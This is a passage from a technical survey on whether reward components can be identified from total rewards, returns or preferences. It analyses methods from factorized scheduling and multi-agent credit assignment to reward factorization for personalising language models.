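Je-Gal and Lee (2026), in *Factorized Scheduling Principle*, apply these ideas to systems that repeatedly choose one item from a set, such as a wireless base station deciding which user to serve next. Their method gives each item a score and picks the highest. The score is a sum of main effects and pairwise interactions,

S(x) = Σ φ_k(x_k) + Σ ψ_kl(x_k, x_l),

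where each feature x_k lies between 0 and 1. Each φ_k must average zero, and each ψ_kl must average zero over either of its features with the other held fixed. All averages use the uniform distribution.

Their Theorem 3.1 states that a score function has at most one decomposition of this form. To prove it, they take two decompositions of the same function and average the difference between them over every feature except x_k. Centring removes every term except the difference between the two versions of φ_k, which must therefore be zero. Averaging over all but two features then shows that each interaction is also the same in both decompositions.

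The theorem applies to a function whose value is known for every combination of features. It does not show that the data determine that function. In the paper's wireless task, a user's waiting time and queue both tend to grow until the user is served, so some combinations may be rare. If so, the score for those combinations depends heavily on the smooth curves used to fit it.

To test recovery, the researchers simulated choices among eight items with four independent, uniformly distributed features. They used a known score function with one interaction, and the reward was the chosen item's score plus noise. The learned function was within 0.013 of the true one in L² distance (the root-mean-square gap). It ranked about 99.4% of item pairs correctly, whether there were 4, 8, 16 or 32 items. Plots of the individual components also closely matched the true ones.

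This test was favourable because the features were independent and the true interaction, 0.6 sin(2πx_1)(x_2 − 0.5), already averaged zero over each feature. If the interaction had been 0.6x_1x_2, the interaction term in a perfect fit would have been 0.6(x_1 − 0.5)(x_2 − 0.5), with the rest moved into the main effects. The true function averages about 1.8, but a sum of centred terms averages zero, so an error of 0.013 is possible only if the fit included a constant or the comparison ignored the overall level. The level doesn't affect the scheduler's ranking, since it adds the same constant to every score.

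Je-Gal and Lee also trained the method on three more realistic simulations with ten items, then tested it on 5 to 20 items without retraining. In warehouse clearance, it had the highest average reward at every size. With 20 items it scored 0.649, against 0.605 for the Whittle index, a classical priority rule. In wireless scheduling, a neural additive model trained separately for each size did better at all four sizes. These rewards don't show whether the components are correct. A better check was a random feature that the researchers had included on purpose. Its learned curve in the wireless task was nearly flat.

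### Contributions estimated by COSAC

*COSAC* studies teams of K agents that act in a fixed order and share one reward. It uses ridge regression to assign numbers to each agent's actions, and notes that the data can never constrain K − 1 directions in those numbers. These directions are the constant offsets from the uniqueness proof, with each agent as a component.

The method then uses the fitted numbers to estimate each agent's advantage, meaning how much its choice changed the expected team reward given what earlier agents had done. The advantage includes a direct effect, from the agent's own number, and an indirect effect, from its influence on later agents. The full advantage depends only on the fitted total, so it is the same for any split with that total, and it is exact if the total is exact.

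The first experiment used simulated teams with four actions per agent and known true advantages. From 16 rounds of play by a team of 16, COSAC's mean squared error was about half that of C3, which replays later agents' decisions and needs extra reward evaluations, and about a thirtieth that of MA-GRPO, which gives every agent the same credit. But 16 rounds can't identify the individual contributions. Identifying the 64 unknowns up to constants takes a rank of 64 − 15 = 49, and 16 rounds provide at most 16 equations, so the ridge penalty determines the rest.

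When the simulation included interactions as strong as the individual effects, the error for teams of four was 0.92, compared with 1.76 for C3. In learning experiments with 300 runs per setting, COSAC's normalised regret was lower than MA-GRPO's for teams of ten (0.102 versus 0.125) but slightly higher for teams of two (0.125 versus 0.116).

Another experiment varied how strongly agents copied the one before them. When there was no systematic copying, a version with only the direct effect did as well as the full method or slightly better. The full method was clearly better once the simulation multiplied the odds of copying by about 22,000. This may be partly because some combinations of actions were missing from the data. If agent 2 always copies agent 1, the data determine only the sum of their contributions for each action. The full advantage for agent 1 uses that sum, but the direct effect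 requires agent 1's contribution alone.

To test interactions, the researchers used a game in which two agents choose from four actions each and earn 1 if their action numbers are both even or both odd, and −1 otherwise. They fitted the reward to 64 noisy rounds in each of 200 games. Adding a term for every pair of actions raised the share of variance explained in new data from 0.184 to 0.643 and cut the second agent's advantage error from 1.742 to 0.643. But when the reward was additive, the extra terms raised that error from 0.026 to 0.099.

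The method also helped train teams of language models. On ten science questions, four-model teams rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer averaged 0.721 over training, against 0.663 with MA-GRPO. On ten programming tasks with three runs each, the averages were 0.948 and 0.867, but one task accounted for 81% of the gain and the difference was borderline (p = 0.051). The true contributions were unknown in both tests, so the estimates could not be checked against them.

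### When only returns are visible

Separate inputs also help an observer who sees only total returns. Suppose the state has k parts that move independently, so any trajectory of one part can occur alongside any trajectory of the others. Suppose also that component i depends only on part i and its own actions, the task never ends, and γ is below 1.

The total return is then a sum of component returns, each of which depends only on the trajectory of its own part. These whole trajectories are the separate inputs. Since all combinations of them occur, the total returns determine every component return up to constants that sum to zero.

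Theorem 3.7 of Skalse and colleagues now applies to each component separately. The remaining changes are

R_i′ = R_i + γΦ_i(x_i′) − Φ_i(x_i) + b_i,

where x_i and x_i′ are the values of part i before and after the step. Each potential Φ_i is zero at the starting values of part i, and the constants b_i sum to zero.

For example, suppose there are two parts, each with its own ring of ten positions and one starting position. At every step, each part either stays where it is or moves one place forward. With separate inputs, 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 numbers remain free. Without them, 400 + 99 = 499 would remain free, because the reward on each of 400 transitions could be divided in any way between the two components, and the total would have 99 free potentials.

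If episodes can end at different times, their length becomes a shared input. A bonus on the last step could then also be moved from one component to another, if both are allowed to depend on whether a step is the last.

In the two-route example, distance and time of arrival do not vary independently, since the choice of route fixes both. But if energy depends only on distance and the task reward only on reaching T, the routes differ only in the distance of their first step, so the difference between their returns, 1 − 0 = 1, must come from energy. Two returns are too few to test that assumption. The same returns could have resulted if the designer had instead given a task reward of 1 for going through B and made both first steps use the same energy.

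## Can a rule for preferring some splits replace labels?

Without labels or known inputs, a program can still choose among the splits that fit the totals by using a rule that scores them on some other property. Such a rule can replace labels only if a single split gets the best score and that split is the true one. The smallest-norm rule meets the first condition but not the second, because it picks the equal split R/k whatever split the designer wrote. Researchers have tried several rules with stricter requirements.

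### Rewards an agent can collect separately

Grimm and Singh treat each component as a resource. A policy that pursues one component should collect plenty of it and little of the others. Let π_i be the best policy for component i alone, and let U_i(π) be the return in component i under policy π, averaged over starting states. With two components, training maximises

J = U_1(π_1) + U_2(π_2) − U_1(π_2) − U_2(π_1).

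A neural network divides each reward using a softmax function, which turns any numbers F_1, …, F_k into positive shares that add up to 1:

R_i = R × exp(F_i) / (exp(F_1) + … + exp(F_k)).

Every split of this form fits the totals exactly, so training only has to improve J.

The softmax also keeps J from growing without limit. In the two-route example, let D_i be B's advantage over C in component i, so that D_1 + D_2 = 1. If π_1 goes through B and π_2 through C, then J = D_1 − D_2 = 2D_1 − 1. Arbitrary transfers could make D_1 as large as we like, and there would be no best split. With softmax shares, J can approach 7 but not exceed it. (The paper's rewards depend only on the state, but the objective works the same way for transitions.)

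| Transition | Total | Designer's task, energy | Split with the highest J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | −1 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| A→C | −2 | 0, −2 | −2, 0 |
| B→T | 4 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| C→T | 4 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
| B's advantage | 1 | 0, 1 | 4, −3 |
| J | | at most 1 | 7 |

The components in the best split effectively reward going through B and going through C. The designer's split into task and energy scores badly because the agent receives both kinds of reward on either route. This result doesn't depend on negative rewards. If we add 2 to the energy reward on both first steps, no reward is negative, but the best split still scores 5 and the designer's scores at most 1.

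Grimm and Singh's Theorem 2 states that if all the terms in J have equal weight, the best split under J is saturated, meaning that each rewarding state's whole reward goes to one component. The proof starts from any split and gives each state's reward to the component whose policy visits that state most, with later visits counting for less. If rewards are non-negative, the policies' total return on their own components is then at least as high as before, although the return on a single component may fall.

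The policies then adapt to the new split, which may change the total reward they collect. The theorem also requires this change, S, to be small enough. The four terms of J would add up to that total if they all had plus signs, so J must rise when S is less than twice the gain in the first two terms.

Saturation suits the two-route example, where one component is zero on every transition. But many real steps have both a positive and a negative component. Suppose a robot's step earns 3 for progress and −1 for energy use, for a total of 2. A saturated split gives 2 and 0. An unsaturated softmax can only divide the 2 into positive parts, so it can't produce 3 and −1 either. If the true components were 1 and −1, the total would be zero, and either split would make both components zero.

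### Ties and failed runs

Grimm and Singh's small grid has 5 by 5 squares and a reward in each corner. An agent that reaches a corner moves to a random square. With two components, training assigned half of the grid to each. With three, one component covered both top corners and the bottom corners had one each. With four, each corner had its own component.

Symmetry makes these answers non-unique. If the four rewards are equal and every starting square is equally likely, rotating the grid by 90 degrees doesn't change the task, so a split into left and right has the same J as a split into top and bottom. If different ways of naming the components count separately, there are at least 4 equally good splits with two components and 24 with three. With four components, the grouping is fixed, but there are 24 ways to name the components. A designer who meant the top corners as food and the bottom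 ones as water could get a left-right split instead.

Training can also end at a split with a lower J. Besides the run that put all four corners in one component, another put three in one component and the fourth in a second. A component can shrink to zero before its policy has learned to collect it, leaving the policy nothing to learn from. Grimm and Singh reduced this problem by giving more weight to whichever component had the lowest return under its own policy. Because these weights are unequal, Theorem 2 doesn't apply to the experiments. Grimm and Singh also learned four decompositions for each experiment and kept the one with the highest score, which helps avoid poor solutions but doesn't determine which to keep when scores are equal.

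Saturation is 0 when a reward is split equally among the components and 1 when one component gets all of it. On three Atari video games, average saturation ranged from 0.940 to 0.995 for two to eight components. With two components, a score of 0.99 means that the larger share is 99.5% of the reward. But putting every reward in the same component would also score 1, so the measure can't show whether the rewards went to the right components. Maps of the learned components suggest that rewards were mostly divided by where on the screen the agent earned them.

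*From Pixels to Factors* (2025) applies a related idea to parts of the state that an agent can control independently. It gives conditions that identify these parts up to their order, but only locally, so the order might differ between regions of the state space. Further conditions ensure the same order throughout. A reward component would similarly be misleading if it represented the task in one region and energy in another.

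### Using the distribution of returns

The rules discussed so far use only average returns. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, used the whole distribution. Their network predicts a distribution for each component return and combines these into a distribution for the total return, as if the component returns were independent. The researchers acknowledge that component returns usually aren't independent, but a version that allowed for dependence performed worse.

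Training minimises

KL(target, Z) − λ Σ KL(Z(a_i), Z(a_j)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. Z is the predicted distribution of the total return, and the target combines the observed reward with the discounted prediction for the next state. The sum covers all pairs of different components, a_i is the action with the highest expected return in component i, and λ is 0.0001. The second term therefore favours components whose preferred actions lead to different total returns.

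This loss has no unique minimum. In each state s, we can add any number c(s) to the first component return and subtract it from the second. The distribution of the total, the preferred actions and the loss stay the same, as long as the network can represent the shifted values. Lin, Zhao and colleagues calculate component rewards by subtracting the discounted next component return from the current one, so this shift would change the first component's reward by c(s) − γc(s′), which is per-component shaping with Φ = −c. They describe the component rewards as arbitrary and use them only for illustration.

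Even with the levels fixed, the distribution of a sum may not determine the distributions of its parts. Suppose two independent component returns are normally distributed, one with mean 2 and variance 3 and the other with mean −1 and variance 1. Their sum is normal with mean 1 and variance 4. Two independent normal components with means 0 and 1, each with variance 2, give a sum with the same distribution. A normal distribution is described by its mean and variance alone, and those two numbers are not enough to recover the two means and two variances of the components.

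The problem also arises with distributions other than the normal. For example, the number of heads in four fair coin flips has the same distribution whether the two components count two flips each or one counts three flips and the other counts one.

### When a sum does determine its parts

Biologists face a similar problem when one measurement of gene activity pools many cells. In *Count Bridges Enable Modeling and Deconvolving Transcriptomic Data*, Fishman, Gowri and colleagues (2026) give conditions for recovering the distributions of the individual cells. They start with a case where recovery is impossible, because the sum of two independent Poisson counts (a standard model for random events) has the same distribution whether their averages are 3 and 2 or 4 and 1.

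Their Theorem B.10 uses the function

C_X(t) = log E[(1 + t)^X],

which determines the distribution of a count X. For independent counts, these functions add up. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Given the available side information, the parts are independent.
2. Each part's distribution belongs to a known family of count distributions, with C_X(t) finite near t = 0.
3. Two lists of the same number of distributions from this family have the same sum of functions only if they contain the same distributions, possibly in a different order.

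The distribution of the sum then determines the distributions of the parts, up to their order. The third condition holds if the functions of different members of the family are linearly independent. Poisson counts fail because C_X(t) is the average times t, so the distribution of the sum depends only on the sum of the averages.

Bonuses that are either 0 or 1 satisfy the conditions. Suppose two such bonuses arrive independently on a step, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. The total is 2 with probability 0.24, 1 with probability 0.62 and 0 with probability 0.14. The two unknown probabilities must therefore multiply to 0.24 and add up to 0.62 + 2 × 0.24 = 1.10. They are the roots of

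p² − 1.1p + 0.24 = 0,

which are 0.8 and 0.3. An observer can recover both numbers but can't tell which bonus has which.

This works only if the bonuses are independent. If each bonus had a probability of 0.55 and both occurred 24% of the time, the total would have the same distribution. Task and energy rewards often depend on the same events, so an observer would need a separate reason to believe they are independent.

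The third condition also excludes constant offsets. Bonuses of 0 or 1 have a fixed level, but rewards in general have no natural zero.

Side information can identify which average belongs to which type of unit. Suppose each unit's type is known. If a group with two units of type 1 and one of type 2 has an average total of 8, and a group with one of type 1 and two of type 2 has an average total of 7, then type 1 units must average 3 and type 2 units must average 2. This works even for Poisson counts.

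Sums of many parts are harder to separate because they approach a normal distribution. Fishman and colleagues show that, for G parts, the standardised features of order m that distinguish the sum from a normal distribution shrink in proportion to G^(−(m−2)/2). Skewness, a measure of asymmetry, has order 3, so a sum of 100 similar parts has a tenth of the skewness of one part. A return adds up many steps as well as several components. If the steps are only weakly related and discounting is slight, the return's distribution may contain little usable information beyond its mean and variance.

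### Components that need few inputs

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RD2*, prefer components that depend on as little of the state as possible. In their test game, an agent gains 2 for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for colliding with a moving monster. The treasure component needs only the positions of the agent and the treasure, and the monster component needs only the positions of the agent and the monster.

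Among all splits with the correct total, the rule chooses one that minimises the combined entropy, or information content, of the inputs that the components use. It also forbids splits in which one component's inputs are all contained in another's. This excludes the equal split, where both components use every input, and the split that puts the whole reward in one component, where the other uses no inputs.

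In practice, each component i has a mask with a number m_il between 0 and 1 for each input l, and its network g_i receives the inputs multiplied by these numbers. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

- (r − g_1 − … − g_k)², which makes the components add up to the observed reward r.
- Σ_i log(Σ_l m_il), which makes the masks small.
- −Σ_{i≠j} log(Σ_l max(0, m_il − m_jl)), which makes the masks different.

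The mask penalty is a rough substitute for entropy, because multiplying an input by 0.01 doesn't remove its information, and larger weights in the network can undo the scaling.

Lin, Yang and colleagues point out that swapping the components gives an equally good split. Both components also take the agent's position as an input, so any function of position can move from one to the other. Each component still uses the same inputs afterwards, so the rule can't distinguish the new split from the old one.

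The rule can also exclude the true split. Suppose a robot's energy reward depends on its speed, and its task reward depends on its speed and position. The task component's inputs then include all of the energy component's inputs, which the rule forbids.

In the treasure game, the researchers gave the network the coordinates of all three objects and trained it on the total reward alone. They report example predictions for each combination of events.

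| Event | True treasure, monster | Predicted treasure, monster | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure only | 2, 0 | 1.85, 0.13 | 1.99 |
| Monster only | 0, −2 | −0.14, −1.86 | −2.00 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0.11, −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Both | 2, −2 | 1.92, −1.84 | 0.08 |

The last row is the most impressive because the network recovers a large gain and a large loss even though the total is zero, just as when nothing happens. Grimm and Singh's softmax would have to give zero for both. The component errors are between 0.08 and 0.16 and have opposite signs in every row, so they mostly cancel in the total.

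The masks also settled on the correct coordinates for each component, which is good evidence that the rule can find separate inputs. The rule doesn't explain why the levels were nearly right, since moving a large function of the agent's position between the components would leave the loss unchanged. The starting weights and the course of training probably kept that function small.

### Faster learning and correct components

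Most of the evidence for these methods on Atari concerns how quickly an agent learns. Lin, Zhao and colleagues compared their method with Rainbow, a strong agent that learns from the total reward, on six games with three runs each. Their method had higher learning curves, and removing the term that separates the components slowed learning. Lin, Yang and colleagues reported that RD2 learned faster than both methods, although it started more slowly while its component rewards were still inaccurate.

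Faster learning doesn't require correct components. RD2's agent chooses the action with the highest summed Q-value, and every split with the same total gives the same sum once learning is complete. An incorrect split could still help by giving the network useful features or simpler values to learn.

Correct components don't guarantee faster learning either. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) divided Atari rewards by hand using each game's rules. Its agent, MD3QN, learned the joint distribution of these components, but on several games it did no better than MMDQN, which learns the distribution of the total return.

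The evidence that the Atari components are correct consists mainly of examples. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots sharks and rescues divers, Lin, Zhao and colleagues found that one component dominated near the surface and the other dominated when the submarine shot sharks. A policy that followed only the shark component soon ran out of oxygen. These examples make the components look meaningful, but they don't measure how much of each reward went to the wrong component.

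In RD2's published examples from Gopher, the agent receives 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. For two catches, the gopher component received 0.61 and 0.59, while the other component received 0.21 and 0.24, more than a quarter of the predicted reward each time. The split was cleaner in one UpNDown example, where a reward of 2 for jumping on a car became 1.98 and 0.03.

Components defined by hand would allow a more systematic check. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) lists exact rules for dividing the rewards of six Atari games, including Gopher and UpNDown, so researchers could score a learned split on every step. But some of these games would be easy tests. In AirRaid, rewards of 25, 50, 75 and 100 each have their own component, so a program could find the correct split by sorting rewards by size alone.

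### Recent tests against known features

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, compared learned features with known ones. They simulated an expert in a 5 by 5 grid who valued two places, home and water, by amounts that changed over time:

r_t = α_1t u_1 + α_2t u_2.

Here u_1 and u_2 mark the two places, and α_1t and α_2t are their weights at time t. The method uses the expert's behaviour to look for rewards that need the fewest features. It makes the rewards at each time a column of a matrix and minimises the matrix's nuclear norm, a practical substitute for its rank.

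Knowing the correct rank isn't enough to separate home from water, because the features u_1 + u_2 and u_1 − u_2, with weights (α_1t + α_2t)/2 and (α_1t − α_2t)/2, give exactly the same rewards as u_1 and u_2 with weights α_1t and α_2t. Shehab and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many choices of features are valid, so they aligned the learned features with the true ones before comparing them. The close match shows that the method found the right two-dimensional space, but the alignment used the true features to find the individual features within it.

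They also tested the learned reward in two new grids. In a grid with added walls, it predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward almost as well as the true reward did (log-likelihood −1.252 versus −1.250). This test depends only on the total reward, so it would give the same result for any choice of features.

A rule can favor a single split that still isn't the true one. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for reward components in people's choices between pairs of language-model responses. A language model represents each response as a list of numbers, and the method subtracts the rejected response's list from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which these differences vary most, and each direction gives a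 reward component. If the variances along the directions all differ, the directions are unique except for their signs, but people's values need not be perpendicular in a model's representation.

The method also makes little use of the preferences. Reversing a choice changes the difference z to −z but leaves zzᵀ the same. The choices affect the directions only through the average difference, which the method subtracts before the analysis.

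Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 components on named attributes. With features from a 2-billion-parameter reward model, one component picked the better response for humour 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a reward model with a single score. The same component tied for best on user-friendliness, at 79.8%, and another was best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. The components therefore contain information about the attributes but don't match them one to one. The researchers also needed labelled examples to find the best component for each attribute.

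Sparsity is another popular rule. Sparse autoencoders are networks that represent a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Three types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth, TopK, recovered them almost perfectly in one of two settings. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that full recovery generally requires the true features to be extremely sparse. Both papers address the same problem of recovering the parts of a sum, although they study internal activity instead of rewards.

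For this reason, *BiasReducer* (2026), which adjusts reward models that favour things like length or flattery, combines a sparse autoencoder with labels. It reserves one coordinate for each named attribute and trains that coordinate on natural differences in the attribute and on responses rewritten to change the attribute. A separate term captures changes that all the rewrites share, so that the named coordinates don't absorb them.

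## Do reweighted totals or overall comparisons separate the components?

An engineer who can't see the components may still be able to change their weights. If doubling the weight on energy moves the total on A→B from −1 to −2, the energy component there must be −1. People with different priorities can provide similar evidence, since someone who cares a lot about energy scores the same transition differently from someone who doesn't. What an observer can learn from either source depends mostly on whether they know the weights.

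### Known weights

Suppose the observer sees m totals on a transition, each with its own known weights:

t_j = w_j1 R_1 + … + w_jk R_k, for j = 1, …, m.

Let W be the matrix with these weights as its rows. By the rank test, the k component values are unique exactly when W has rank k, which takes at least k weight vectors. On A→B, the weights (1, 1) and (1, 2) give

task + energy = −1

task + 2 × energy = −2.

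Subtracting the first equation from the second gives an energy value of −1, which leaves 0 for the task. The same two weightings work on every transition, so they determine all eight values in the two-route example. Weights of (1, 1) and (2, 2) would not determine them, because the second total is always twice the first.

With too few weightings, the observer can still identify some components. For example, if there are three components and the weights are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), the totals determine R_3 and the sum R_1 + R_2, but not R_1 and R_2 separately.

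When the totals are noisy, some weightings give more precise estimates of the components than others. If each total has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the weights (1, 1) and (1, 2) give standard errors of 1.4σ for energy and 2.2σ for the task. Replacing (1, 2) with (1, −1), which turns the energy penalty into a bonus, would reduce both standard errors to 0.7σ.

Reweighted returns separate the component returns in the same way. The return through B is 1 with weights (1, 1) and 0 with weights (1, 2), so its energy return is −1 and its task return is 2. An observer with k independent weightings can therefore work out every component return, but can't detect per-component shaping, because it changes none of these returns.

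### Comparisons under stated weights

In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) show a teacher two trajectory segments and a known weight for each reward component. The teacher picks the better segment under those weights, and the program fits a separate reward function for each component to the teacher's choices.

Stated weights make even an errorless teacher informative about sizes. Suppose one segment is better for the task and the other for energy. As the task weight rises from 0 to 1 and the energy weight falls to match, the teacher's choice switches at some point. If it switches at a task weight of 0.25, then

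0.25 × task difference + 0.75 × energy difference = 0,

so the task difference is three times the energy difference, with the opposite sign. The segments all have the same length, however, so an unknown constant remains in each component.

Mu and colleagues prove that such a teacher can guide an agent to every policy on the convex Pareto front. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one component without doing worse on another. The convex part of the front contains the policies that are best for some set of weights. In an energy-management task and a highway-driving task, agents that used the learned rewards outperformed agents that used the true ones. As with GRD, better performance doesn't show that the learned components match the true ones.

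Drago and colleagues object that the method demands a lot of the teacher, who has to score each drive on both safety and speed to compare two drives with a weight of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on speed. They also acknowledge that the stated weights supply the information that plain comparisons lack.

### Unknown weights

Now suppose several people weigh the same components differently, and the observer knows each person's total on every transition but nobody's weights. Put the totals in a matrix P with one row per person and one column per transition. Then P = WR, where W holds the people's weights and R holds the components. For any invertible k × k matrix A,

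WR = (WA⁻¹)(AR),

so the components AR, with weights WA⁻¹, fit equally well.

If W and R both have rank k, any other factorisation P = W′R′ with k components has components that span the same space as the originals. So R′ = AR for some invertible A, and the weights must be W′ = WA⁻¹. The totals determine what each person values overall, but leave the k² entries of A free.

The table shows three factorisations for two people in the two-route example. Each cell gives the value or weight for the first component, then the second.

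| | Designer's components | People's own totals | Another solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0, −1 | −1, −2 | 1, −1 |
| A→C | 0, −2 | −2, −4 | 2, −2 |
| B→T and C→T | 4, 0 | 4, 4 | 4, 0 |
| First person's weights | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Second person's weights | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 3 |
| B's advantage | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | −1, 1 |

B can be equal to, better than or worse than C on the first component, depending on the factorisation. Adding more people doesn't help to tell these cases apart. For example, a third person with designer's weights of (1, 3) has a total equal to twice the second person's minus the first's in every column, so it adds no information.

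Still, k² can be small. With two components and 360 transitions, one person's step totals leave 360 values free, while the totals of two people with different priorities leave only 4. If everyone has the same priorities, W has rank 1 and the extra people's totals add no information.

### Anchors that fix the linear map

Knowing the weights of k people is enough to separate the components if those people's weight vectors are linearly independent. Knowing all the component values on k transitions is also enough if the transitions' value vectors are linearly independent. In the two-route example, the transitions A→B and B→T meet this condition, with values (0, −1) and (4, 0). A→B and A→C fail it because A→C's values, (0, −2), are a multiple of (0, −1).

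Knowing where each component is zero also helps separate them. If the observer knows that the energy component is zero on B→T and the task component is zero on A→B, the components can't mix, and only the scale of each is undetermined. Setting one person's weights to (1, 1) then fixes both scales, though this choice is only a convention unless that person really has those weights.

Requiring weights to be non-negative and add up to 1 does not alone determine the components. It makes each person's reward a weighted average of the components. If people's task weights range from 0.3 to 0.7, the two components could be the rewards of the two most extreme people, or any pair further out along the same line. The components become unique, apart from their names, if the observer also assumes that for each component, someone cares only about that component.

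### Personalised language models

Several recent methods for adapting language models to individual users rely on this factorisation. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a small set of shared reward functions from many users' comparisons and gives each user non-negative weights that add up to 1. For a new user, it keeps the shared functions fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes few comparisons.

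In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) allow weights of either sign. They attribute unstable training to the invertible matrix described above, so they penalise the sum of squared weights. This discourages extreme scales, but rotating the weights doesn't change their sum of squares, so every rotation of the components still fits equally well.

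This ambiguity hardly matters for personalisation, because if the shared functions change to AR, a new user's weights can change to compensate and the predicted preferences stay the same. Shenfeld and colleagues needed 10 to 20 answers from each new user, and people preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the functions in such models as scoring distinct styles, such as conciseness or formality. But fitting the functions to users' choices does not make each one correspond to a single style instead of a mixture, which matters to anyone who tries to name them.

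Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that a suitable choice of matrix can give a single function any degree of similarity to a named concept without changing any prediction. They therefore interpret only users' whole rewards and the shared reward, which is the part common to all users.

Moving a fixed amount from the shared weights to every user's individual deviation changes no prediction, so the split between them is also a convention, set by the training penalties. In the settings used to analyse the shared reward, the penalty on deviations was 1,000 times the penalty on the shared part. At the optimum, this makes the average deviation a thousandth of the shared part, so the shared reward is almost the same as the average user's reward.

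The researchers tested their method on 60 simulated users with known and often opposite tastes. With a single function, it correctly predicted 89.0% of new choices, while LoRe predicted 50.9%, little better than chance. With two functions, LoRe reached 88.8%. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it needs a second function that reverses the first to represent users with opposite tastes. The same population can therefore appear to have one component or two, depending on whether the method allows negative weights.

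Accurate predictions also didn't guarantee accurate rewards for individuals. In tests that varied how much the simulated users differed, only about half of the users had a learned reward that was closer to their own true reward than to someone else's.

On two datasets of real people's choices, PRISM and Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from individual weights. On Community Alignment, removing all the individual deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. When they added a strong artificial difference between two groups to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method could have found differences of that size. Weaker differences may exist, but the fitted weights show too little useful variation to separate the components, so these data support a single shared total.

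They also found an error in LoRe's published code. It stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected response as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response from the punctuation, and all the shared functions converged on that signal. After the correction, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from.

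### Learning weights when the components are known

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, appear to solve the harder problem. They describe the reward components as latent and set out conditions for identifying the underlying structure from comparisons. Their model assumes that a person privately combines the components with unknown weights w and then chooses between two trajectories. The log-odds of the choice are

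η w · Δ,

where Δ is the difference between the trajectories' component returns and η measures how consistent the person is.

Their Theorem 5.2 states that logistic regression recovers w if the observed differences Δ span all k dimensions. But logistic regression takes each Δ as an input, so the component returns must already be known. The published algorithm computes them from the known reward functions. If the components were also unknown, only w · Δ would be identifiable, because replacing Δ with AΔ and w with A⁻ᵀw leaves it unchanged for any invertible matrix A.

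The theorem is still useful for inferring how someone weighs known components. The spanning condition matters even in the two-route example, where the component returns are (2, −1) through B and (2, −2) through C. Their difference is (0, 1), so choices between the routes reveal the weight on energy but not the weight on the task. Adding an option to do nothing, with returns (0, 0), would reveal both weights if η were known. If η is unknown, a rule such as requiring the weights to add up to 1 has to set their scale.

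The theorem gives a sample size proportional to k/ε² for an error of order ε in the weights, but the proof supports only k/ε⁴. The proof bounds the error in the weights by the square root of the error in the training loss, so it needs a loss error of order ε², which by its formula requires k/ε⁴ comparisons. Standard theory for logistic regression does give the k/ε² rate under suitable conditions, so the theorem is probably correct even though this proof doesn't establish it.

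Cherukuri and Lala tested their method on a simulated thermostat that balances energy efficiency and comfort. The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7, and the average estimates were 0.232 and 0.768. Ordinary logistic regression did about as well, with a total error of 0.139 compared with 0.136 for their method. The main difference was that their method produced a range of weights by fitting resampled data. One fixed pair of weights generated all the preferences, so this range reflects sampling error rather than a variety of human values, and it would shrink to a single point with enough data.

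### A judge who can answer "incomparable"

Drago and colleagues study a case in which the components and their levels are unknown and nobody states any weights. A judge compares two trajectories and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The last answer is for pairs whose components conflict, such as when one drive is faster and the other is safer. Most methods discard these pairs as errors, although the pairs show where the components conflict.

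Let δ_i be the first trajectory's advantage in component i, S the sum of these advantages, and D their spread:

D = √[(δ_1 − S/k)² + … + (δ_k − S/k)²].

The model gives each answer a score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | S/2 |
| Second is better | −S/2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | κD + β |

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four. The numbers α and β set the judge's general tendency to call trajectories equal or incomparable, and κ > 0 sets the sensitivity to conflict. (The paper writes γ for κ.)

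With κ = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0, the model behaves as hoped. The last row compares B with C in the two-route example.

| Advantage in task, energy | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
| 3, −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |
| 0, 1 | 26% | 9% | 42% | 22% |

The model suits at most three components. "Incomparable" should be the most likely answer in any extreme conflict, which requires κ to be above a minimum that grows with k. It should also be less likely than a clear preference whenever one trajectory is better on every component, which requires κ to be below a maximum. κ can be between 0 and 0.71 with two components and between 0.31 and 0.61 with three, but no value meets both requirements with four or more.

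### What the four answers identify

The log-odds of "first is better" against "second is better" equal S. Comparing the other two answers with these two gives α and the combination κD + β. The answers depend on nothing else, so even with unlimited data, an observer can learn about the components only through their sum and spread.

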